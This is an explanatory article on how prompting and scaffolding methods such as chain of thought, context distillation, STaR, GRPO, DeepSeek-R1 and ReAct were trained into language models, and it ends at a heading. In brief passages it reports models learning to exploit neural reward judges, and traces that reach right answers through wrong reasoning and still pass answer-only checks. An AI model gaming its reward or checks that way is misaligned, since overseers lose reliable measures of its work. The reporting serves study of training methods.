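# Prompting and scaffolding techniques later trained into AI models

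## How a procedure outside a model can become part of it

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Users found early on that they could get much better results from a model without changing it. They asked for the reasoning before the answer, connected the model to a calculator or a search engine, fed its drafts back to it with a request for criticism, or ran it many times and kept the best result. Developers have since trained models to do much of this without users having to set it up.

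That history matters for researchers who have chosen to do capability-neutral interface work, which changes how people or programs use a model and is meant to make it more useful for some task without advancing general AI capabilities. If developers can train later models to do unaided what such an interface made earlier models do, is this work an indirect form of general capability research?

### One question, four ways of answering

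Suppose someone asks a model how many pencils a school has left after it receives 347 boxes of 28 pencils each and teachers take 5,219 pencils. The correct answer is 4,497. The model's response depends on its input, called the prompt, and on its weights, the numbers inside it that training changes and that stay fixed while people use it.

If a prompt asks for 347 × 28 − 5,219 and requests only a number, the model has to produce the first digit of the answer without having written down the product of 347 and 28. If the user adds "work through it step by step", the model writes that 347 × 28 is 9,716, and then that 9,716 − 5,219 is 4,497. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and it helps because each line the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The added instruction is a prompting technique, a way of wording the input that changes how the model works without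 changing its weights.

A model needs more than a prompt to use a calculator. It can write a request such as "347*28-5219", but ordinary software, known as a scaffold or harness, has to detect the request, do the calculation, paste the result into the text and call the model again. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment what it can do, excluding code that alters the model's internals. A scaffold can also have the model revise its answer. For example, if the model makes a borrowing error and answers 4,597 instead of 4,497, the software can send the answer back with a request to look for mistakes, then call the model once more to write a corrected version.

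Each of these runs produces a trace, a text record of the question, the reasoning, any tool calls and their results, and the answer. Language models train on text, so when a scaffold produces good work, its traces can be used as training data.

Absorption means training a model to do unaided what a prompt or scaffold used to make it do. *Harness Annealing* (2026) defines the goal as maintaining performance after the outside support is removed, so doing well with the full harness attached does not show that a model has absorbed anything. *EvoIn* (2026) writes the process as $(M, H_0) \to (M, H^*) \to (M^*, H_0)$. A model $M$ starts in an ordinary harness $H_0$, works for a while in a better one, $H^*$, and is then retrained as $M^*$ and returned to $H_0$. If $M^*$ outperforms $M$ there, the difference has moved into the weights. Some of a scaffold's benefit may still remain outside them. *Understanding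 the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves under standard assumptions that some scaffolds compute things a model of fixed depth cannot learn to compute alone.

### Training a prompt in

A fixed prompt is the simplest thing to train into a model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Putting this prompt before every query made the models behave better, but it took up space in their limited input and required extra computation each time.

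Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt teaches it to produce that text, when the aim is for it to act as if the prompt were there. In one example from the literature, the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list becomes more likely to write similar lists but does not predict 64 when the list is absent.

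Their alternative was context distillation. Take the original model with the prompt $C$ in front, record the probabilities it gives to each next token over a large body of text $X$, and train a copy to give the same probabilities with no prompt. In symbols, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the copy in training, and $D_{KL}$ a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. On many of their evaluations, though not all, the copy did about as well as the prompted original. Human raters preferred the original in about 53% of comparisons, so a little may have been lost on the way.

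*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned this into a general method. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher gets detailed instructions with each question, while the student gets only the question and is trained to give the teacher's answers. With instructions for ten language tasks, training raised the student's score, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt, so training put about three quarters of their benefit into the model's weights.

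Another experiment removed the written steps as well as the instructions. A small model that had trained on 500 worked sums could add eight-digit numbers with 93% accuracy if it wrote out its steps. The student was trained on only the sums and the final answers, and its accuracy at answering directly rose from 0% to 95%. Most of the techniques that developers later trained into models kept the written reasoning and removed only the instruction to reason.

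A student can outperform its prompted teacher, which Snell and colleagues took as a rough ceiling. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that a student trained on the teacher's text must continue its own text when in use, including its mistakes. They have the student write an answer without the prompt, then train it to bring its probabilities for each token of that answer closer to the prompted teacher's. On medical questions, a small Llama model scored 59.4% without a prompt, 66.4% with an optimised prompt, 71.0% after the older kind of distillation and 76.3% after theirs. Practice probably explains part of this, since the student trained on thousands of medical questions and the prompted model on none of them.

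### Keeping the runs that pass a check

Context distillation copies the prompted model's mistakes along with everything else. Developers can do better on tasks where a program can check the answer. They usually run the model with the procedure several times on each of many problems and discard every trace whose answer fails the check. They then remove the procedure's instructions from the remaining traces, leaving only the question, the work and the answer. Finally, they use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce these traces, and repeat the process with the improved model.

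Zelikman, Wu and colleagues built an early version of this loop for step-by-step reasoning in *STaR* (2022). Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran it on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), using 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 programming tasks. Models trained on their own checked solutions improved more than models trained on solutions written by people. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems. They restarted each round's training from the original model because this better preserved its performance on other tasks.

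Fine-tuning a model on a scaffold's output without first removing the instructions can make the model more dependent on the scaffold. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of written guidance that an agent (a model acting through tools in a loop) can load when a task calls for them. Of 3.35 million real agent runs, only 3.2% loaded a skill and went on to act. From these they selected good runs that used broadly reusable skills, such as debugging, and deleted the loading step and the skill's text while keeping what the agent did afterwards. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the edited runs and another on runs with the loading left in. On new tasks with the skill text withheld, the model tried to load a skill 16.7% of the time before training, 44.5% after training on the unedited runs, and 2.6% after training on the edited ones.

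The edited traces also brought the larger gain in quality, 54% against 16%, though an AI model judged quality from short, replayed continuations. But the copy trained only on edited traces also mostly stopped loading skills that held private or task-specific information, which training on general habits cannot replace. Mixing some unedited traces back in fixed this. Liu and colleagues conclude that general procedures belong in the model, since most users never load them.

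Deletion is not always enough. If a scaffold offered a special spreadsheet tool but the finished product will have only a command line, the traces contain many actions the model cannot take. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a second agent that knows the better scaffold's guidance. The agent corrects the model's steps while the model works, using only actions that will still be available to the model later.

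### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 maths problems with known answers, and a model makes four independent attempts at each. With a step-by-step prompt, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is $0.7^4$, or about 0.24, so about 760 problems yield at least one usable trace, and the 4,000 attempts yield about 1,200 correct traces. If the chance of success were only 10% without the prompt, the same number of attempts would yield about 400 correct traces, spread over about 344 problems. The prompt therefore more than doubles the number of problems the model can learn from.

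Fine-tuning on the 1,200 traces makes the model more likely to write similar text when it sees a question with no instruction to show its working. It learns to start with the working, and it shifts towards the methods that happened to end in right answers. It learns few new facts, because it wrote every trace itself. Mostly, it learns to work through problems to a right answer without being asked, and to do so more often than the three times in ten it managed when asked.

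The other 240 problems contribute nothing, because they have no correct trace to copy and the check shows only that an answer is wrong, not where the reasoning failed. In this example all the problems are equally hard, so four more attempts at each of the 240 would solve about 182 of them. Real problems differ in difficulty, and as *I-SDPO* (2026) notes, one then has to average the failure probability over the problems. Suppose half the problems have a 60% chance of success and the other half have none. The average is still 30%, and the developer still collects about 1,200 correct traces, but they cover only about 487 problems, all from the easier half. Further attempts at the harder half are wasted. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone".

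Outside help can let a model solve some problems it could not solve alone. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening of a known solution, long enough to make success possible. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and deleted the hint before training. Singh and colleagues also tried hints and got many more traces with right answers but wrong reasoning. These traces pass the check because it covers only the answer.

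### Copying traces or scoring results

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to make a given text more likely, regardless of who wrote it, by maximising $\log p_\theta(\text{trace} \mid \text{question})$ over the kept traces. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely in order to maximise the expected score. Nobody has to show the model a procedure, so it can find a strategy that appears in no demonstration, as Verma (2026) stresses in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training.

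Fine-tuning a model on its own correct attempts is closely related to reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues observed that if right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the wrong attempts drop out of the basic reinforcement learning update, leaving only fine-tuning on the right ones. According to Singh and colleagues, the difference is in the sampling. Their loop collects a large batch of attempts from a frozen model and then trains on that batch, while standard reinforcement learning keeps collecting new attempts from the model as it changes.

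Wrong attempts also get a use. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25. The right attempt gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right attempt and away from the wrong ones. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In the invented example, about 8 problems would be lost because all four attempts were right, in addition to the 240 that fine-tuning could not use either.

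Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared ways of training a 7-billion-parameter maths model on its own attempts, with four attempts per problem. The model averaged 23.6% on three maths benchmarks before this training. Repeatedly fine-tuning it on its correct attempts raised the average to 52.3%, and GRPO, which also learns from incorrect attempts, raised it to 56.3%. Fine-tuning on correct attempts alone reached 56.1% with two standard corrections from reinforcement learning, reweighting older attempts and capping the size of each update. In this setting, most of the improvement came from the model's own successes, and learning from failures added little. Fine-tuning on successes improved the model faster at first, but it reduced the variety of the model's attempts, and GRPO overtook it.

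Reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce. One of Verma's runs stayed at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps. Verma's search agent was stuck in a similar way, because it wrote malformed queries and every attempt failed alike. After fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed traces, some attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning then had successes to reinforce. Many developers therefore fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, went through this sequence twice. The traces for the initial fine-tuning can come from a prompt or a scaffold, even when the later training never refers to the procedure that produced them.

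## Step-by-step reasoning: from a prompt to reasoning models

Researchers trained language models on written-out solutions several years before anyone showed that a prompt alone could get models to write them. The history in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) begins with Ling and colleagues (2017), who trained a model from scratch to solve algebra word problems by writing steps in ordinary language before the answer. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) collected a larger set of such solutions and used it to fine-tune a model already trained on general text. Their dataset, GSM8K, contains 7,473 grade-school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing, each taking two to eight steps to solve. Most of the experiments below use it.

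Nye and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To predict the output of a short Python program, the model first wrote out the result of each line. To add 29 and 57, it would write that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then give the answer, 86. According to Zelikman and colleagues, models trained with scratchpads perfectly solved the kinds of sums they had trained on and also did well on unfamiliar kinds, while models trained to answer directly did neither.

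So training did not simply follow prompting. The training approach was held back because solutions were hard to obtain. People had to write thousands of them, or a program had to generate them from a template, which works only if somebody already knows a general method for the task.

### Eight worked examples and one sentence

Wei and colleagues used a prompt containing eight example questions, each followed by a few sentences of reasoning and the answer, and then the new question. The comparison prompt had the same examples without the reasoning. They wrote the examples by hand, did not tune them, and used the same eight on four of their five maths benchmarks. They tested the prompts on five families of models without changing any weights. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that the largest model in each family solved.

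| Model | Examples with answers alone | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Prompting a model with eight examples slightly beat the best earlier result, which was 55%. That result came from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on the GSM8K training set and paired with a second model that judged its answers.

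Whether the technique helped depended on the model's size. The accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% when its prompt included reasoning, and small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. The technique also didn't help with problems that take only one step. PaLM solved 94.1% of a set of one-step word problems with or without it.

Wei and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the written reasoning improved accuracy. They tested three altered versions of the prompt on LaMDA, which had scored 6.5% on GSM8K when the examples in the prompt gave only answers and 14.3% when they included full reasoning.

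- In one version the examples showed only an equation before the answer. LaMDA scored 5.4%. On easier problems the equation did help, raising the score on one benchmark from 43.2% to 50.1%, though full reasoning reached 57.9% there. GSM8K questions seem to be too involved for the model to turn into a formula in one go.
- In another, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. This gives it extra tokens, and so extra computation, without any content. It scored 6.4%.
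- In the last, the reasoning came after the answer. If the examples helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, the order should not have mattered much. It scored 6.1%.

Together these results fit the explanation that written steps help because the model can read them before it answers. The dots result comes from a model that was given dots only in a prompt, so it does not rule out training a model to use them.

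How well prompts of this kind worked also depended on who wrote them. On a task about whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one researcher's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third could.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got models to reason step by step without worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then called the model again with its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get an answer that software could read. This raised a GPT-3 model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a benchmark of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. With eight worked examples,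 the same model scored 93.0% and 48.7%, so one general-purpose sentence produced about four fifths of the improvement that the examples did on both benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, however, the sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

A sentence that short cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the ability was mostly in the weights already. Wei and colleagues similarly concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the right prompt can get a model to reason, developers should be able to train it to reason without that prompt.

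### STaR: the prompt as a source of training data

Zelikman and colleagues acted on this in the same year with STaR, which used the loop of sampling, checking and fine-tuning described in the previous section. They took their starting examples almost directly from the prompting work. For their experiment on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, they reused Wei and colleagues' ten worked examples and lightly edited the reasoning.

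They put these ten examples in front of each of 9,741 training questions and had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write reasoning and an answer for each. They kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. For the questions the model got wrong, they collected a second set of reasoning using the answer hints described earlier. For example, in a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint was the word "correct" beside "grocery cart". They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on both sets of reasoning, gave the questions to the resulting model, and repeated the process until the score stopped rising.

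GPT-J scored 36.6% with the worked examples and no training. The loop raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A GPT-3 model thirty times larger reached 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave only 60.0%, which shows that the model's own reasoning was better training material than the human-supplied answers by themselves.

The best results, though, came from leaving the worked examples in the input during fine-tuning, so the prompt was not completely removed. Without the examples, the score with hints was 69.9%.

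STaR treats a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. That is a fair assumption for GSM8K. When Wei and colleagues read fifty of LaMDA's correct solutions, they found almost none that reached the right number through bad reasoning. The assumption is much weaker for a question with five options, since guessing succeeds a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues encountered this problem when they made the model's sampling more random to get more usable attempts. The model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those attempts made it perform worse.

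The loop also needs a model that already solves some problems. In an experiment on addition, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right at the start, even with worked examples. With hints, it produced enough correct working to learn from, and one round of training raised its score to 32%. After sixteen rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right. The loop failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. GSM8K was hard for GPT-J. The loop raised its score there from 3.1% to just 10.7%, and hints helped it solve only another 0.5% of the training problems. In 2022, the models that researchers could freely train were barely good enough to benefit from the method.

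### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI applied the same idea at scale in o1, which it announced in September 2024. o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought taught o1 to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question.

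OpenAI did not describe the reward, the training problems or the starting data, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much prompted reasoning went into o1. It also showed users a summary instead of the chain of thought. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the model's reasoning without training that reasoning to look acceptable. The competitive reason makes sense because anyone who could read o1's reasoning could have fine-tuned a model on it.

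The Chinese company DeepSeek published the fullest account of how to train such a model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly after general pretraining. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit the strategies the model could find. Human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

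Every training question still came inside a prompt template. The template described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons, then answers, enclosing each part in a pair of markers. This prompt is closely related to "Let's think step by step". The researchers included no advice on how to reason so that they could see what the model would develop.

Two equally weighted rules set the reward. An accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right. Software checked this by comparing the answer with a known one or by running code against test cases. A format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the markers. The researchers decided against using another neural network to judge the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges over long training runs.

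For each question the model made 16 attempts, and GRPO compared them using the formula in the previous section. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct. Every attempt gets the same format reward, so it cancels out, and only accuracy matters. As in the earlier example, a quarter of the attempts are correct, so each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt in 16 were correct, it would get about +3.87 and the others about −0.26, so GRPO reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

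The format reward trains the model to follow the template when some attempts ignore it. Suppose that one of the 4 correct attempts gives its answer without the markers, and that each reward is worth one point. The other three correct attempts score 2. The correct attempt without markers scores 1, as do the 12 wrong attempts that use them. The three attempts that score 2 get about +2.08 and the other 13 get about −0.48, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer without markers as strongly as from the wrong ones.

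Neither reward depended on the length or content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its responses grew steadily from hundreds of tokens per problem to thousands. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and one intermediate version interrupted itself with what the researchers called an "aha moment". Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

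Reinforcement learning did more than train in the behavior that the old prompt produced. The model was given the template both at the start of training, when it scored 15.6%, and at the end, when it scored 77.9%. It already reasoned when asked, and training made it far better at reasoning.

### Where prompts entered R1's training data

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read because they switched between English and Chinese partway through. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions because its reinforcement learning had used only problems with checkable answers. To fix these problems, DeepSeek's researchers built R1, which they released for general use. They started again from the same pretrained model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They used prompted reasoning at several points in this process.

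The researchers started with a few thousand examples of good reasoning, which they called cold-start data. They had R1-Zero attempt each problem in a set several times and kept the attempts that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. The researchers then put the rewritten traces into a prompt as examples and had a language model rewrite the rest to match. People checked the results. The researchers also prompted DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, to tidy the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question. For very simple sums, they used Wei and colleagues' technique almost unchanged. They showed DeepSeek-V3 a couple of questions such as 5 + 4, each with a sentence or two of thinking and an answer, and had it continue in the same way.

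After fine-tuning the model on this data, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning much as they had trained R1-Zero, but added a reward for sticking to one language. They accepted the slight drop in performance this caused because it made the output more readable. They then used the model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning traces for a second, much larger round of fine-tuning.

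They also added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions. For some of these tasks, they prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a chain of thought before its answer and trained R1 on the result. They left out the chain of thought for trivial messages such as "hello". This is a clear case of absorption, because R1 learned to reason about a request for a poem without the prompt that DeepSeek-V3 was given.

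The researchers measured the model after each stage. In the table, the AIME column is the percentage of competition problems the model solved, and the last column is the percentage of test prompts on which it followed every instruction.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| After the cold-start examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
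| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, after a last round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The cold-start examples made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at competition maths. R1's final AIME score was only two points above R1-Zero's. So in this case the curated reasoning mainly made the model's writing more readable, and most of its skill at maths came from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but Guo and colleagues had R1 write "I" because they thought users would find that more engaging. They warn that this livelier style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since it reflects the researchers' choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

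R1-Zero also had some exposure to earlier models' reasoning. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from other models. But the researchers found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they accept that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They also think the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data exposed the model to much written reasoning, which would help explain why it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

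### What the prompt is worth now

Worked examples are the prompting technique that has most clearly lost its value. Guo and colleagues report that putting examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and they advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. The results from 2022 had supported including examples.

The change began before reasoning models were common. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that for the Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, worked examples no longer produced better results than simply asking the model to think step by step. The examples still helped mainly by getting the output into the format the experimenters wanted.

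*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on GSM8K with three models of that generation. Mathstral is a small model specialised for maths, Qwen2.5-7B is a general model trained heavily on reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B is a general model with less of this training. The last column gives each model's best score with any number of worked examples from the GSM8K training set.

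| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Adding the sentence raised Llama's score by 14 points, but raised the scores of the two models with more training in reasoning by only about 2. Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model that already has its own way of solving problems by making it imitate someone else's style as well. In a further test that supports this, they replaced the dataset's solutions with ones Mathstral had written, and its score recovered to as much as 85.5%, about the same as with the sentence alone.

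These are small, old models. The best recent measurement is *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), which covers 36 models, including Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship. The prompt's value is normally measured by comparing a model's accuracy when asked to reason with its accuracy when asked for the answer alone. The researchers began from the problem that many models now reason in both cases. Without any instruction about showing working, the 29 open models in the main experiment gave long replies to essentially every GSM8K question. They still gave long replies 43% of the time when told to give only the final answer, and a third of the time when told not to show working under any circumstances. In a sample of the long replies from the 43%, about two thirds contained reasoning, and the rest mostly repeated the question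 or added other padding.

Ariel and colleagues had to force the model to answer directly. They wrote the opening of the answer into its reply and cut it off after 16 more tokens. The measured gain from step-by-step prompting depends on whether it is compared with these forced answers or with replies to a request for the answer alone. With Qwen4-Max's built-in reasoning mode switched off, step-by-step prompting raised its score on competition maths problems by 2.7 percentage points over asking for the answer alone and by 16.0 points over forcing it.

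The gap between those numbers is close to what one would expect if the model were simply reasoning unasked. Let $w$ be the share of long replies to the request for a bare answer, $C$ the accuracy with step-by-step prompting and $F$ the accuracy of forced answers. If long replies are as good as prompted reasoning and short ones are as good as forced answers, the instruction to reason should add

$$(1-w)(C-F).$$

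Qwen4-Max gave long replies 79% of the time, so the prediction is $0.21 \times 16.0 \approx 3.4$ points, not far from the measured 2.7. So on these problems the model still benefits a lot from written reasoning but gains little from being told to produce it. The 16 points may overstate the value of reasoning somewhat, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the model in other ways.

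A prompt can still turn the reasoning off, sometimes by accident. Showing the models five example questions with answers but no reasoning, the format Wei and colleagues used as their baseline, cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. In 2022, such examples helped a little, raising GPT-3's accuracy from 10.4% to 15.6% in tests by Kojima and colleagues.

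Models have also absorbed step-by-step reasoning unevenly. When asked for only the answer to GSM8K problems, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still gave long replies 41% of the time, and one with 8 billion did so 27% of the time. The largest Mistral model, with 675 billion, never did. Size does not explain these results, but differences in training probably do. The comparison is becoming hard to make for the newest flagship models from three leading developers, because users can no longer turn off their reasoning.

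Asking for reasoning still makes a large difference on some tasks, for better or worse. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions at several levels. At one level, a prompt to reason raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another, the models had to return their answer as JSON, a strict format for structured data, and most of the open models did worse when asked to reason. The share of Mistral-7B's replies that were valid JSON fell from 70.4% to 7.3%, probably because the reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer.

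## Tool loops: from ReAct prompts to trained agents

A model that reasons step by step can use only its weights and the text in its context. If it gets a date wrong early in its reasoning, later steps build on the mistake. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting", prompted models to alternate between reasoning and looking things up.

ReAct runs as a loop. The model writes a thought, usually a sentence or two about what it needs to find out, and then an action in a fixed format. Software carries out the action, adds the result (the observation) to the text, and calls the model again. For factual questions, the model had three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with a given title, or a list of similar titles if there was no such article. `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page, and `finish`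 gave the answer. The search tool was deliberately weak so that the model would have to find the right page by reasoning.

They taught the model this format with a few examples written by hand. One example asks whom the creator of *The Simpsons* named the character Milhouse after. In paraphrase, it goes like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I only need to find the origin of Milhouse's name. | `search[Milhouse]` | The article's opening, which gives the character's creator and voice actor |
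| This doesn't mention the name's origin. I can look for "named after". | `lookup[named after]` | A sentence tracing the name to President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| So the answer is Richard Nixon. | `finish[Richard Nixon]` | |

Yao and colleagues describe the idea formally as an enlarged set of actions. At step $t$ an agent has a context $c_t$, made up of everything it has observed and done so far, and picks an action from a set $A$. ReAct replaces $A$ with

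$$\hat{A} = A \cup L,$$

where $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of language. A thought is an action from $L$. It changes nothing in the outside world and produces no observation, but it joins the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. Thoughts therefore help for the same reason as the lines of a chain of thought. Since $L$ has no limit, an agent starting from nothing could hardly discover which thoughts are useful. The method needs a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing.

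### What the prompt achieved

The main experiments used Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The comparison prompts were ReAct examples with parts deleted. One kept only the thoughts, which made it an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and another kept only the actions and observations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

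| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and chain of thought | 35.1 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, a model with access to Wikipedia did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory. The researchers read 200 traces to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of the failures with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain of thought. In one common pattern, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover.

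The combinations in the last row use each method as a fallback for the other. On HotpotQA, the scaffold ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 chains of thought. On FEVER, it worked better to vote first and switch to ReAct if no answer won at least half the votes. The researchers wrote these rules for when to look something up and when to rely on the model's memory, rather than leaving the choice to the model. Systems trained specifically for the two benchmarks still scored far higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

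ReAct had a clearer advantage on long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, a player might have to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp, which can take more than 50 moves. Across six versions of the prompt, ReAct succeeded in 71% of games in its best trial, 57% on average and 48% in its worst. The best of six trials with actions alone succeeded in 45%, and an earlier system trained on about 100,000 expert games for each type of task succeeded in 37%. Without thoughts, the model lost track of what it had already done or failed to break the goal into smaller ones. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for actions alone and 59.6% for expert humans.

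### Training on ReAct's own traces

When Yao and colleagues tested smaller PaLM models (8 billion and 62 billion parameters) on HotpotQA, ReAct did worst of the four basic prompting methods, probably because these models could not learn both reasoning and acting from six examples. The researchers then borrowed the approach of STaR, described in the previous section, by collecting 3,000 ReAct traces that ended in correct answers and fine-tuning the smaller models to write such traces when given only the question. They did the same with each of the other methods.

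After this training, ReAct performed best of the four methods. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct traces beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. The paper that introduced the ReAct prompt therefore also showed that fine-tuning on a few thousand ReAct traces could replace it.

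Fine-tuning on bare answers or on chains of thought worked much less well, and those models soon got worse with further training. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because such examples mostly teach a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while ReAct traces teach it how to find facts. A model that has learned to search for an article and then look for a phrase in it can do the same for questions it has never seen. Fine-tuning taught the model this habit and the format, but not the contents of Wikipedia, and the model still needed software to run its searches.

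### Trained tool use before and after the prompt

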